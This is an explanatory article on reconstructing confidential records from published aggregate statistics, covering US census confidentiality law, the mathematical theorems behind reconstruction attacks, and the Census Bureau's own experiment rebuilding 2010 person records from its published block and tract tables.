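# Rebuilding confidential records from published statistics: the US census case and AI audit reports

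## What a census publishes and what it must keep secret

Reconstruction means working out individual records from published aggregate statistics, such as counts, totals and averages. Statistical agencies long treated these numbers as safe to publish because they describe groups rather than individuals. The US Census Bureau, which counts the country's population every ten years, tested this assumption on its 2010 census tables and found that it could rebuild individual records from them. It then protected the 2020 census with a newer method, differential privacy. In June 2026 its parent, the Department of Commerce, banned that method.

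### Tables, records and blocks

The Bureau publishes mostly tables, or tabulations, which count the people or households that share certain characteristics, such as women aged 30 to 34 in a county. Each cell is the published answer to one query, a question put to a confidential dataset. The Bureau also releases microdata, files with one record per person, so that researchers can relate characteristics that no table combines.

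The Census Bureau publishes figures for areas as small as a census block. According to the Bureau's *What are census blocks?* (2011), a census block in a city looks like an ordinary block with streets on all sides, while one in a remote area may cover hundreds of square miles. Blocks nest inside tracts, counties and states, so adding them up gives figures for almost any larger area, including the legislative districts that states redraw after each census. The Bureau does not draw blocks to hold a set number of people. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by current or former Bureau staff, reports that 6,207,027 of the 11,078,297 blocks in 2010 had residents. Those inhabited blocks held about 50 people on average, and some held only one.

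About 57 percent of the people in the 2010 census were the only ones in their block with their combination of sex, year of age, race and Hispanic origin, according to the Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021). A typical block has only a few dozen residents, and the census form allowed far more combinations than that. Respondents could choose one or more of six race categories, which makes 63 possible answers. Two categories of Hispanic origin and two of sex bring the number of combinations to 252 before age is included.

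### The duty of confidentiality

Title 13 of the United States Code, the federal census law, contains two confidentiality provisions. Section 8(b) lets the Secretary of Commerce release tabulations and other statistical materials as long as they do not reveal information reported by or for any one respondent. Section 9 forbids using the responses for anything other than statistics, letting anyone but sworn staff examine individual reports, and publishing anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. Under section 214, as reproduced in the Census Bureau's *Title 13*, an employee who discloses protected information faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

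In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that these provisions together "preclude all disclosure of raw census data reported by or on behalf of individuals". The Census Bureau relies on this passage in its question-and-answer page, *Disclosure Avoidance*.

Neither provision mentions names. Publishing a record without a name can still break the law if someone can tell whose it is. Attaching a name to such a record by matching it to another file is called reidentification, and it is often feasible. In one case, researchers matched supposedly anonymous health insurance data with public voter rolls and identified the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. McKenna and Haubach (2019) recount the case in *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, a Bureau report, and sort disclosures into three kinds. Identity disclosure reveals who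 a record belongs to. Attribute disclosure reveals something sensitive about a person, household or business. Inferential disclosure lets someone estimate a respondent's characteristics more accurately than they otherwise could, and almost any useful statistic allows this to some degree. For people and households, the Bureau concentrates on identity and attribute disclosure. Much of the later argument over the 2010 tables is about where to draw the line between those two and inferential disclosure.

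Many respondents would not mind a stranger learning their age or sex, but the census also records how household members are related. From this an outsider might learn that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted or that an elderly person lives alone. Abowd and colleagues also give the example of a tenant whose household exceeds the occupancy limit in the lease. People who expect such facts to leak are less likely to answer the next census, so a breach of confidentiality would also make the Bureau's data less accurate.

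McKenna and Haubach point out that the statutes require the Bureau both to publish data and to protect them, but do not specify how to balance the two.

### The rules for 2010

The Bureau began with the Census Edited File, which contains the responses after staff had corrected errors and filled gaps. Before making tables, it applied swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households. The Bureau looked for households that stood out where they lived and swapped them with households elsewhere that matched on several characteristics, including household size and the number of adults. It kept secret both the matching rule and the share of households it swapped.

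The result was the Hundred Percent Detail file, which held 308,745,538 records, one for every person in the count. Only some of the households in the file had changed places.

The Bureau computed more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables from this swapped file. Most of the tables gave figures for single blocks, and only swapping and aggregation protected those figures. Many of the statistics can be calculated from others. For example, a block's total population is the sum of its men and women. Even so, the Census Bureau estimates that the core tables about persons contained about 8 billion non-redundant numbers, roughly 25 for every person counted.

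Microdata from the same swapped file had to meet much stricter rules. The Bureau released only a sample of records, covering 10 percent of housing units and 10 percent of people in group quarters such as dormitories and prisons, according to IPUMS's *2010 Sample Design and Estimation*, an extract from the file's codebook. Each record's location could be no more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. The Bureau also replaced values on some records with artificial ones, altered ages in large households, merged detailed categories and capped the highest values of some variables. The full swapped file, with its block codes, stayed confidential. The Bureau had thus judged before 2010 that swapping alone did not make individual records safe to release.

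The rules treated tables more lightly because statistical agencies had assumed for about half a century that aggregation by itself protects people. On this view, a table is inherently less revealing than the records behind it because each cell combines many people into one number. The 2010 rules are sensible if this assumption holds, but they contradict themselves if someone can turn the tables back into records. In that case, the Bureau has in effect published the kind of file its rules forbid, one that covers everyone and includes block codes.

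### How two totals reveal one person

An invented example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a block has 40 residents and the agency publishes two tables about it. One counts residents of all ages by race, with 28 White and 12 Asian. The other counts only residents aged 18 and over, with 28 White and 11 Asian. Every number in both tables covers at least 11 people, so a clerk checking for small cells would pass both.

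Subtracting the second table from the first leaves a table of the block's children, with no White children and one Asian child. A neighbor who knows which family has the child would then know how that family answered the race question. In 2010 the Bureau published both kinds of table for every inhabited block. It also published a table of young residents by sex and single year of age, which would show the child's sex and age.

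The same arithmetic works for any total. Let S(G) be the sum of some quantity, such as income, over a group G, and let x be the value for one member of the group. Then

S(G) − S(G without that member) = x.

A rule that every published number must cover at least ten people, or at least a hundred, does not prevent the disclosure of one person's data. If a company with 1,000 employees publishes its total payroll and the payroll of the 999 who are not its director, subtracting one from the other gives the director's exact salary. Averages allow the same calculation wherever group sizes are public, since an average times the size of its group is a total. An agency can look for pairs of tables that differ by one person. Finding disclosures is much harder among billions of overlapping totals, where the revealing combination may involve dozens of cells, no two of which differ by a single person.

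Even after swapping, subtracting one table from the other would still isolate one child, because the 2010 procedure held the number of people and the number of adults in each household fixed. Swapping does add doubt about the last step, because the family in the tables might really live in another block. The amount of doubt depends on how many households the Bureau swapped and how often it picked the ones that stood out.

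### Methods of disclosure avoidance

The Bureau uses the term "disclosure avoidance" for any method that keeps published statistics from revealing individual responses. In 1920 its staff began checking tables of business data and hiding or merging the cells that seemed revealing. In 1930 the Bureau stopped publishing figures for small areas because it could not prevent disclosure there. By 1940 it was applying similar techniques to data about people.

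Suppression leaves out cells or whole tables. In 1970, for instance, the Bureau withheld tables that described fewer than five households. Complementary suppression leaves out further cells so that nobody can work out the first ones by subtraction, as in the example of the child above. Coarsening uses wider age groups, larger areas or rounded numbers. Both methods keep the published figures close to the truth but remove detail. By the 1980s census users were complaining about the number of blanks.

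In 1990 the Census Bureau turned to noise infusion, which makes random changes to the data or to the results. Swapping was the main form used in the census from 1990 to 2010. Another technique, "blank and impute", deletes a value that would make someone easy to identify and fills the gap with a value from a statistical model. Synthetic data replace real values, or entire records, with ones that a model generates. Not everyone would call all of these noise, but the definition has had legal weight since the 2026 ban. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), both swapping and synthetic data count as noise infusion.

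Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. An agency sets the limit by choosing a number called the privacy-loss budget. A larger budget gives more accurate statistics but weaker protection. To stay within the limit, the Bureau's 2020 system computes the statistics and then adds random amounts to them. Swapping instead alters the records before any statistics are computed, and the changes carry through to every table.

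### The main dates

- **2003:** Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, two computer scientists, prove that sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about a confidential dataset let an attacker rebuild almost all of it.
- **2017:** The Bureau decides to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy.
- **August 2021:** The Bureau releases the data that states use to redraw their districts, the first 2020 figures under the new protection. The state totals of April 2021, which decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, were counts without noise, as the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* confirms.
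- **2025:** A summary paper by Abowd and colleagues on the 2010 tables appears in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The full technical report is a Bureau working paper, first issued in 2023.
- **June 2026:** The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) takes effect and rules out noise infusion in new publications of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

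An AI audit report is a published account of tests that a developer or an outside evaluator has run on an AI system. It may include dozens of scores but withhold the test questions and individual results. Could a reader reconstruct the withheld material from those scores, as the Census Bureau reconstructed its records from its published tables?

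## Proofs that enough totals reveal the records behind them

Overlapping totals can reveal individual records even when no two of them differ by a single person. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how few totals this takes and how much error an agency has to add to prevent it.

### The model: a list of secret bits

The proofs use a simplified dataset of n people. Each person i has one secret bit, dᵢ, which is 1 if the person has some medical condition and 0 if not. A query counts the people in a chosen subset who have the condition, so the exact answer is the sum of their bits. The attacker knows who belongs to each subset, sees the answers and tries to work out every bit.

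No statistical agency answers questions about hand-picked lists of people, so the model looks artificial. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) brings it closer to practice by splitting each record into facts the attacker already knows, such as age and eye color, and a secret bit, such as whether the person has a certain condition. Queries select people only by the known facts, as in "How many women over 60 with blue eyes have the condition?" An attacker who knows those facts can tell whom the query covers, even though it names nobody.

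Limiting each person to one secret bit makes the results only slightly less general. The list can include everyone who might be in a dataset, with each person's bit recording whether they are in it. With small changes, the theorems also hold for secrets that are whole numbers or amounts of money.

### Exact answers

Suppose three people have the bits d₁, d₂ and d₃, and an agency publishes two sums:

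d₂ + d₃ = 2
d₁ + d₂ = 1

The first sum can only be 2 if d₂ and d₃ are both 1, and then d₁ must be 0. These two equations determine all three unknowns only because each unknown must be 0 or 1.

These two queries do not work for every list. If both answers had been 1, the lists 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 would fit equally well, and they disagree about all three people. An attacker wants subsets that leave no such ties, whatever the bits are. For four people, three sums are enough:

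A = d₁ + d₂ + d₄
B = d₁ + d₃ + d₄
C = d₂ + d₃ + d₄

Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives A + B − C = 2d₁ + d₄. The result is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it determines both bits, because d₄ is 1 if the result is odd and d₁ is 1 if it is at least 2. In the same way, A + C − B gives d₂ and B + C − A gives d₃. Every subset has three members and none contains another, so a check for subsets that differ only by one added person would not detect the problem.

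Reconstruction takes fewer sums per record as the dataset grows. Mathematicians studied this problem in the 1960s as a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins by weighing groups of them. Bernt Lindström found a way to determine 1,024 bits from 255 sums. For large n, about 2n/log₂(n) well-chosen exact sums are enough to determine n bits, or roughly 100,000 sums for a million people with one bit each.

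Counting the possible answers shows why the number cannot be much smaller. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to n, so m answers can distinguish at most (n + 1)ᵐ lists. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so m must be at least n/log₂(n + 1). The extra factor of two arises because the sum over a large subset usually lands within a few multiples of √n of its middle value, so each answer carries only about half the information that this count allows.

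### Answers with errors

An agency can make this calculation fail by rounding its answers or adding noise. If A is off by one, A + B − C switches between odd and even, and the attacker gets d₄ wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, proved that only large errors protect people. Their theorems depend on the number of queries and on E, the largest error in any answer, counted in people.

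One theorem covers an attacker who has unlimited computing power and gets an answer to every possible query, one for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n people. If every answer is within E of the truth, the attacker can rebuild the list with at most 4E people wrong. In a dataset of 1,000 people, the attacker could get at least 800 right even if every answer were off by as much as 50.

The attacker goes through all possible lists and keeps the first one whose sums all lie within E of the published answers. Some list must pass, because the true one does. Suppose the chosen list has a 0 for more than 2E people whose true bit is 1. One of the queries covered exactly those people. Its true sum is more than 2E and its sum in the chosen list is 0, so no published answer can be within E of both. The chosen list therefore makes at most 2E mistakes of this kind. By the same reasoning, it makes at most 2E mistakes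 in the other direction, so at most 4E in all.

Even thirty people have more than a billion subsets, so nobody would run this attack on a real population. But Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, conclude from the theorem that no altered copy of a dataset can both protect the people in it and give accurate answers to every question a researcher might later ask. An agency therefore has to choose which questions to answer accurately.

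Dinur and Nissim also proved that an attacker with an ordinary computer can get all but a vanishing share of the bits right, using on the order of n(log n)² queries about random subsets, if E is small compared with √n. This attack needs far fewer queries than the exhaustive search, but in a dataset of a million people it works only if errors are well below 1,000, while the exhaustive search tolerates errors in the tens of thousands. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) later reduced the number of queries to a fixed multiple of n.

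### Why a wrong list fails

The efficient attack replaces the exhaustive search with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear constraints. The attacker lets each unknown bit take any value between 0 and 1. Each published answer then becomes a constraint that the values for the people in the subset it covers must add up to within E of that answer. The attacker uses a computer to find values that meet all the constraints, then rounds each one to 0 or 1.

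To see why the result must be close to the truth, consider a candidate list that is wrong about D people. A random subset includes each of them with probability one half, and each one included moves the candidate's sum up or down by one relative to the true sum. Some of these shifts cancel, so the gap between the two sums is typically about √D/2. A query rules out the candidate if the gap exceeds 2E, because both sums must lie within E of the same published answer.

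Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 people, that every answer is within 5 of the truth, and that a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 people. On a random query, the candidate's total typically differs from the true total by about 16. The candidate survives only if the difference is 10 or less, which happens a little under half the time, so the chance that it survives 11,000 random queries is below 1 in 2¹¹⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so about one query per person is enough to rule out, almost certainly, every list that is wrong about 1,000 people or more. If candidates can contain fractions, there are infinitely many of them, so Dwork, McSherry and Talwar check a finite set of points chosen so that every candidate lies close to one of them.

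Carefully designed queries make the proof much shorter. Dwork, Smith and colleagues present a version from 2008 in which each query divides everyone into two groups and asks for the count in the first group minus the count in the second. There are n queries, arranged so that any two people are in the same group in exactly half of them. To estimate one person's bit, the attacker adds the answers to the queries in which that person was in the first group and subtracts the others, which cancels out everyone else's bits, then divides by n.

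If each answer is off by at most E, the squared errors of all n estimates add up to at most E². Rounding gives the wrong bit only when an estimate is off by at least one half, which adds at least one quarter to that sum. So rounding gets at most 4E² people's bits wrong, however large the dataset is.

When an agency publishes ordinary counts, the attacker has to compute each difference from two of them, which doubles the number of queries and the possible error in each difference. If every count is within E of the truth, the attacker now gets at most 16E² people wrong. With a million people and about two million counts, each within 10 of the truth, that is at most 1,600 people. In a population of n, the attacker is right about at least nine people in ten as long as the errors stay below √n/13, which is about 77 when n is a million.

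### When some answers are wildly wrong

An agency could defeat the attack described so far by keeping most answers accurate and falsifying the rest completely, because a single wildly wrong answer can leave the constraints with no solution. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar changed the linear program to find the list with the smallest total gap between its sums and the published answers. A few wildly wrong answers then add to the total gap of every candidate list, including the true one.

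One attack uses weighted sums, in which each person's bit is multiplied by a random number from a bell curve. It succeeds if fewer than about 23.9 percent of the answers are arbitrary and the others are reasonably accurate. Above that share, it can fail completely. The threshold comes from the shape of the bell curve. The true list and a false one give different answers to most queries, and the largest 23.9 percent of those differences make up half of their total. Falsifying those answers can make the false list fit better than the true one, but falsifying fewer cannot. With simple plus-or-minus-one weights, the attack tolerates the same share of arbitrary answers, though a small, fixed number of bits may stay wrong.

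The authors estimate that the number of queries in this proof grows as 2π/(0.239 − ρ)³ times n, where ρ is the share of wild answers and n is the number of people. If 10 percent of answers are wild, that means about 2,300 queries per person. An actual attack may need far fewer than the proof requires. Earlier experiments on the equivalent problem in signal processing had succeeded with two measurements per unknown when nearly 30 percent of the measurements were wrong. The authors attribute the difference to the errors in those experiments, which were not chosen to do the most damage.

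Most agencies would choose which answers to falsify without looking at the queries, and the attack then works as long as fewer than half of the answers are wrong. If an agency instead adds independent noise that is equally likely to raise or lower each answer, the attack works even if nearly all of the answers are wildly wrong. To stop the attack with such noise, an agency must therefore add errors on the scale of √n to almost every answer.

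With unlimited computing power, an attacker needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. With a smaller share, the attacker may be unable to identify the true list but can still reduce the number of candidates. If a quarter of the answers are accurate, there is a set of four candidate lists, one of which is nearly right. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) deals with answers that are accurate at most 1 percent of the time. Nobody can rebuild the whole list from such answers, but for at least one person, the paper's attack can work out that person's bit from everyone else's, correctly at least 90 percent of the time, using on the order of n³ queries.

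### Ordinary cross-tabulations

Agencies publish tables that count people by combinations of characteristics, not sums over random subsets. In *The Price of Privately Releasing Contingency Tables*, Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2010; later version with Jonathan Ullman) proved that such tables can also reveal the records behind them. In their model, the attacker knows d yes-or-no attributes of each person and wants to learn one more, and the agency publishes every table that crosses k attributes. A cell that combines k − 1 known attributes with the secret one is a sum of secret bits over the people who share those known attributes. This is the kind of query Dinur and Nissim considered.

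The attacker recovers nearly every secret bit if the error in each cell is well below √n and n is small compared with dᵏ⁻¹. Tables that combine more attributes therefore let the attack work with fewer known attributes. Ignoring constants, an attack on a million people would require about a million known attributes if the agency published only two-way tables, about a thousand with three-way tables, and about 32 with five-way tables.

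The proof was difficult because the cells overlap. For example, some women over 60 also have blue eyes. Earlier proofs had relied on choosing subsets independently or designing them to differ, so the authors had to prove a new result about matrices whose rows depend on one another. They still assumed that the known attributes are random. In real data, attributes such as age, marital status and household size are correlated, so tables that cross them carry less new information than they would under that assumption.

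Some statistics that do not look like totals contain them. A logistic regression estimates each person's probability pᵢ of having the condition from known attributes. The usual fitting method chooses the coefficients so that, for each attribute x,

Σ xᵢdᵢ = Σ xᵢpᵢ

where both sums run over everyone in the dataset. An attacker who has the published coefficients and knows the attributes can calculate the right-hand side, and so learns a weighted sum of the secret bits. Each coefficient gives one such equation. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) extends the attack to several kinds of release that are not obviously linear.

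### How much error prevents reconstruction

An agency that answers about n sufficiently varied queries on n people needs errors of roughly √n or more to be safe from reconstruction. Further queries raise this requirement slowly. Dwork, Smith and colleagues show that with answers for m random subsets, reconstruction succeeds as long as the error stays below a constant times √(n log(m/n)). For a million people, going from two million queries to a billion only about triples that limit. If the attacker has answers for all 2ⁿ subsets, the limit is a fixed fraction of n.

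An error of this size matters much more for small areas than for large ones. The square root of the 2010 population is about 17,600, or 0.006 percent of the national count. The square root of 50, the average population of an inhabited census block, is about 7, or 14 percent. These figures show only the scale, because the constants in the proofs are loose. The proven limit of √n/13 guarantees reconstruction of a 50-person dataset only if the errors are about half a person or less, which means whole-number counts must be exact. The proofs don't establish whether reconstruction is possible when a block's figures are off by two or three.

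A simple scheme shows that √n is the right scale of error for reconstruction. An agency could draw a random half of its records, compute every statistic from that half and double the results. Sampling error would be around √n, or a little more if there were many queries. An attacker who learned everything about the sampled half would still have to guess the other half's bits. If the bits were random, no attack could get more than about three quarters right overall, yet the sampled half would have no protection. Cohen and colleagues use the example to warn that preventing reconstruction is not the same as protecting privacy.

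Differential privacy, a stronger guarantee that limits the effect of any one person's record on what an agency publishes, also requires a minimum amount of error. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) considers an agency that publishes d averages, each the share of people with a given attribute. For a fixed strength of protection, the error in each underlying count must grow at least in proportion to √d, and the paper proves that this bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. With n = 10,000 people and d = 1,000,000 averages, √d is 1,000 while √n is 100. Stopping an attacker from rebuilding the whole list can therefore take much less noise than limiting what anyone can learn about each person on it.

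### Which sets of tables are rich enough

All of these theorems assume queries that are random, specially designed or very numerous, and an agency's actual tables may be none of these. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) correctly objects that the theory "does not mean that every database can be uniquely reconstructed", since several datasets, perhaps many, may be compatible with the same published statistics. In the three-person example, for instance, two answers of 1 are compatible with two lists that differ on every person.

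Some common kinds of table are weak in this sense. In a histogram, such as a count of people by age group, each person falls into a single cell. If 8 of the 20 people in a cell have the condition, the cell doesn't show which 8, and no other cell helps identify them. Threshold counts, such as the number of people below each age, are also much less revealing than counts of random subsets. Cohen and colleagues note that an agency can satisfy differential privacy for queries like these with errors far below √n.

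Whether a given set of queries is rich enough depends exactly on a quantity called its partial discrepancy. For any two lists that disagree about at least a chosen share of the people, say 10 percent, there is a largest difference between their sums on any one query. The partial discrepancy is the smallest value of this largest difference among all such pairs. If it is more than 2E, no two such lists can fit the same published answers, and an attacker with enough computing power gets at least 90 percent of the bits right. If it is less than 2E, the same published answers could have come from either list in some pair, and no attacker can reliably tell which.

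The criterion is hard to apply because the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of people. An attacker can avoid some of this work by choosing each query after seeing earlier answers, but a census reader has only the published tables. For real-valued data, according to *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (2026), the best achievable accuracy is still unknown when an attacker must fix all approximate queries in advance.

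A rough count suggests that the 2010 census tables held enough information to determine the records behind them. A person's sex, age, race and Hispanic origin amount to about 15 yes-or-no facts, and the Bureau published about 25 non-redundant numbers per person. The tables were also exact counts of the swapped file. But this count cannot show that only one set of records fits the tables, so the Census Bureau had to solve integer programs, which are searches for whole-number solutions, on its own tables.

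### What a rebuilt bit is worth

Dwork, Smith and colleagues distinguish reconstruction from learning a general fact. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a reader may conclude that a particular smoker is at risk. They do not count this as a breach of the smoker's privacy, because the reader would conclude the same if the smoker had not taken part. The reconstruction theorems hold for every possible list of bits, including one produced by tossing coins. No general pattern could help an attacker guess such a list, so whatever the attacker recovers must come from the individual records.

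Real confidential traits are rarely split as evenly as coin tosses. Suppose that 1 percent of a million people have the condition. Someone who guesses that nobody has it is right about 99 percent of them without seeing any statistics, so a theorem that guarantees the attacker nine correct bits in ten guarantees less than this guess achieves. The guess makes 10,000 mistakes. For the attack with designed queries to guarantee fewer, 16E² must be below 10,000, which means the errors must be below 25 people rather than 77. The rarer the condition, the more accurate the published answers must be before the proofs guarantee any gain over guessing.

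The proofs also assume that the attacker already knows the other facts about each person, and often who each person is. Without a name, the attacker has only a secret bit attached to a set of characteristics. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar point out that an attacker who rebuilds the list and later learns enough about someone to recognize their row will then learn their bit too. How often this happens depends on what other files the attacker has and how accurate they are, which can't be determined from a theorem about sums.

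## The Census Bureau's experiment: rebuilding the 2010 records from published tables

Theorems about random sums cannot establish whether a particular set of census tables reveals the records behind it, so Abowd and colleagues at the Census Bureau tried to rebuild the 2010 records from 34 of that year's 180 table sets. They tried to recover the census block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin of every person counted. They used only published numbers, as an outsider would, and checked the result against the confidential files.

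### What the tables fix before any calculation

Of the 34 table sets, 18 gave figures for blocks and 16 for tracts. All of them described persons rather than households. Together they held 5.0 billion independent statistics for populated areas, about 16 for every person counted.

Table P12 counts the males and females in a block in 23 age groups. Table P14 counts residents under 20 by sex and single year of age. P12 has separate groups for ages 20 and 21, so the two tables together give exact ages up to 21 and 16 wider groups above that, such as 22 to 24, 25 to 29, and 85 and over. That makes 38 age groups for each sex, or 76 cells, and the Bureau published the count in every one. Anyone can therefore write out the only list that fits the tables, with one row per resident giving the correct block, sex and age group.

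Tables P8 and P9 do nearly the same for race and Hispanic origin. P8 counts all residents by the 63 possible race answers. P9 counts Hispanic residents as a single group and everyone else by race. Subtracting P9's race counts from P8's gives the races of the Hispanic residents, so an outsider knows exactly how many people in the block reported each of the 126 combinations of race and Hispanic origin.

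This leaves two exact lists for each block, one of sexes and age groups and the other of race and ethnicity answers, and the task is to match them. The most useful tables for this are P12A to P12I, which repeat P12 for nine racial and ethnic groups, such as Asian residents, Hispanic residents or people of two or more races. P10 and P11 repeat P8 and P9 for adults only, which separates their answers from children's. The tract tables break down similar groups by single year of age.

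### Matching the lists by hand

In a block with one resident, every table describes the same person, so the records don't need to be matched across tables. Abowd and colleagues give the example of one in Yankton, South Dakota. P12 has a 1 in a single cell, which gives the person's sex and age group. P14 gives the exact age if the person is under 20 and contains only zeros otherwise. P9 shows whether the person is Hispanic and, if not, which races they chose. For a Hispanic resident, P8 gives the race. Tract tables may narrow an adult's age further, for example if only one person of that sex and race in the tract falls in the age group.

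With more residents, an attacker has to combine tables. The paper's other example is a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama. An invented block of six shows how the combination works with fewer numbers:

| Table | What it counts | People in the invented block |
|---|---|---|
| P12 | Sex by 23 age groups | Female: one 5–9, one 35–39, one 70–74. Male: one 10–14, one 40–44, one 70–74 |
| P14 | Sex by year of age, under 20 | A girl of 8, a boy of 11 |
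| P12A | Sex by age, White only | Women 35–39 and 70–74 |
| P12B | Sex by age, Black only | Man 40–44 |
| P12D | Sex by age, Asian only | Man 70–74 |
| P12G | Sex by age, two or more races | Girl 5–9, boy 10–14 |
| P12H | Sex by age, Hispanic | Woman 70–74 |
| P8 | Race, all residents | 2 White, 1 Black, 1 Asian, 2 both White and Black |

Tables P12 and P14 give the sex and the age or age group of all six residents. P12A, P12B and P12D give the race of the four adults, and P12H shows that only the older woman is Hispanic. P12G shows that both children are of two or more races, and P8 shows that those races are White and Black, the only multiracial combination reported in the block. Only one set of six records is consistent with all of these tables.

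Now suppose that the girl is White and Black while the boy is White and Asian. P8 counts one person with each combination, and P12G still shows only that both children are multiracial. None of the 34 tables shows which child has which combination, so two sets of records fit. If the boy were instead a man of 30, P10 would show which person has which combination, because it would count the White and Asian person among the adults.

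### Five billion equations

Written as algebra, the problem for one block is

A x = c

where x has one entry for each possible type of person and gives the number of residents of that type. With 38 age groups there are 2 × 38 × 126 = 9,576 types. The list c contains the published numbers, and each row of the matrix A states which types a published number adds up. The count of multiracial boys aged 10 to 14, for instance, is the sum of 570 entries of x: five ages, 57 combinations of two or more races, and Hispanic or not.

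The Bureau published fewer numbers per block than there are types, so the equations alone would have many solutions. But the entries of x must be non-negative whole numbers, and most cells in a small block are zero. If a cell is zero, every type it covers must also be zero. In the invented block, P12 and P14 leave only six possible combinations of sex and age group, which reduces the 9,576 types to 756 before the attacker uses any race tables.

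Abowd and colleagues gave a slightly different form of the problem to Gurobi, a commercial integer programming solver. They listed every record that might exist in a block, by single year of age, and gave each a variable equal to 1 if the record was present and 0 if not. P12 limited the number of copies of each record. If a block had 50 women aged 22 to 24, the program created 50 variables for 22-year-old Asian Hispanic women, since there could be no more than 50 of them.

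The program solved one tract at a time because the counts for a tract's blocks must add up to its published totals, such as the number of White non-Hispanic women aged 37. A solution always exists because the Bureau made all the tables from one file. Where several solutions fit, Gurobi picked one arbitrarily, and the team did not use statistics to choose the most plausible. The team also ran a version that used only the block tables.

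### How far apart two solutions can be

Finding one set of records that fits the tables proves little if very different sets also fit. The team therefore ran a second integer program, which searches for the solution that differs most from the one already found. Let x̂ be the counts in the rebuilt block, x̃ the counts in another solution, and n the number of residents. Changing one record lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the share of records that differ is

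Σ |x̂ᵢ − x̃ᵢ| / 2n

Solution variability is the largest share of records that can differ between two reconstructions that both fit the published tables. The second program finds only the largest distance between the rebuilt file and any other solution. Two other solutions might be farther apart than that, but no more than twice as far.

In the altered version of the invented block, the two solutions differ on both children, or 33 percent of the records. Doubling that gives an upper limit of 67 percent, which shows that the limit can be well above the largest actual difference between solutions.

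Both programs need only published tables, so an outsider can run them. If the second program finds no alternative, exactly one set of records fits the tables. The Bureau made the tables from the swapped file, so that file must fit them, and the rebuilt records must be identical to it on block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. An attacker can be certain of this match without seeing any confidential data. Unlike the theorems, this check works on whatever tables an agency has published.

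### Results

Abowd and colleagues report that solution variability was zero in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Their breakdown by block size gives a somewhat lower count of 4,308,382 blocks, or 69.4 percent, with 88.6 million residents, still more than a quarter of the population. The higher figure comes from ranking blocks by variability and dividing them at every fifth percentile. The group that ends at the 70 percent mark seems to include about 36,500 larger blocks, averaging some 240 people, in which a few records could differ.

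Nationally, alternative solutions can differ from the rebuilt file on about 10 percent of records. Any two reconstructions can therefore differ from each other on at most twice that share, or 20.1 percent of records, and only in race or Hispanic origin. This limit compares ages only by group, so exact ages can differ in many more records. The 5 percent of blocks with the most variability, where 53 million people lived, account for about half of the uncertainty about race and Hispanic origin.

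Small blocks are the easiest to rebuild. The table below compares three files by block size. It counts two records as equal if they agree on block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin. "Original" means the Census Edited File, which holds the responses before swapping.

| Residents in block | People (millions) | In blocks with only one solution (%) | Rebuilt file matches swapped file (%) | Swapped file matches original (%) | Rebuilt file matches original (%) |
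|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 10–49 | 67.6 | 71.6 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| 50–99 | 69.1 | 31.1 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| 100–249 | 80.0 | 11.4 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| 250–499 | 42.9 | 2.7 | 92.5 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
| 500–999 | 27.0 | 0.7 | 91.6 | 98.9 | 90.8 |
| 1,000 or more | 14.0 | 1.2 | 92.1 | 99.3 | 91.7 |
| All | 308.7 | 28.7 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 91.9 |

Each additional table can only rule out solutions. In an earlier run without P8 and P10, 65 percent of blocks, where 82.9 million people lived, had zero variability. Adding those two tables helps because P9 and P11 alone do not show in detail which races Hispanic residents chose. Abowd and colleagues put the gain from adding them at 14.3 million people, but that number depends on the 97 million figure and may be too high.

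An outsider can use the published tables to reconstruct the record of one person in Montana who reported being non-Hispanic and of four races: White, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. The person's block has 15 people and zero solution variability, so the outsider can be sure that the record is in the swapped file. Only 7,460 people in the country gave that combination of answers. The Bureau's 2010 rules for microdata would not have let it identify a group that small, let alone give the person's block.

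In 2022 the Bureau approved the release of the rebuilt file. The paper's public archive includes the rebuilt records of 29 tracts in which every block has only one solution, along with the programs and inputs needed to rebuild all 308,745,538 records.

### Checking against the confidential files

To compare the rebuilt file with the original responses, the team matched records within each block, using each record at most once. They first looked for records that agreed on everything, including exact age, and then matched the rest using the 38 age groups. Of the rebuilt records, 91.9 percent agreed with the original when age was compared by group, and 46.6 percent agreed when exact age was required.

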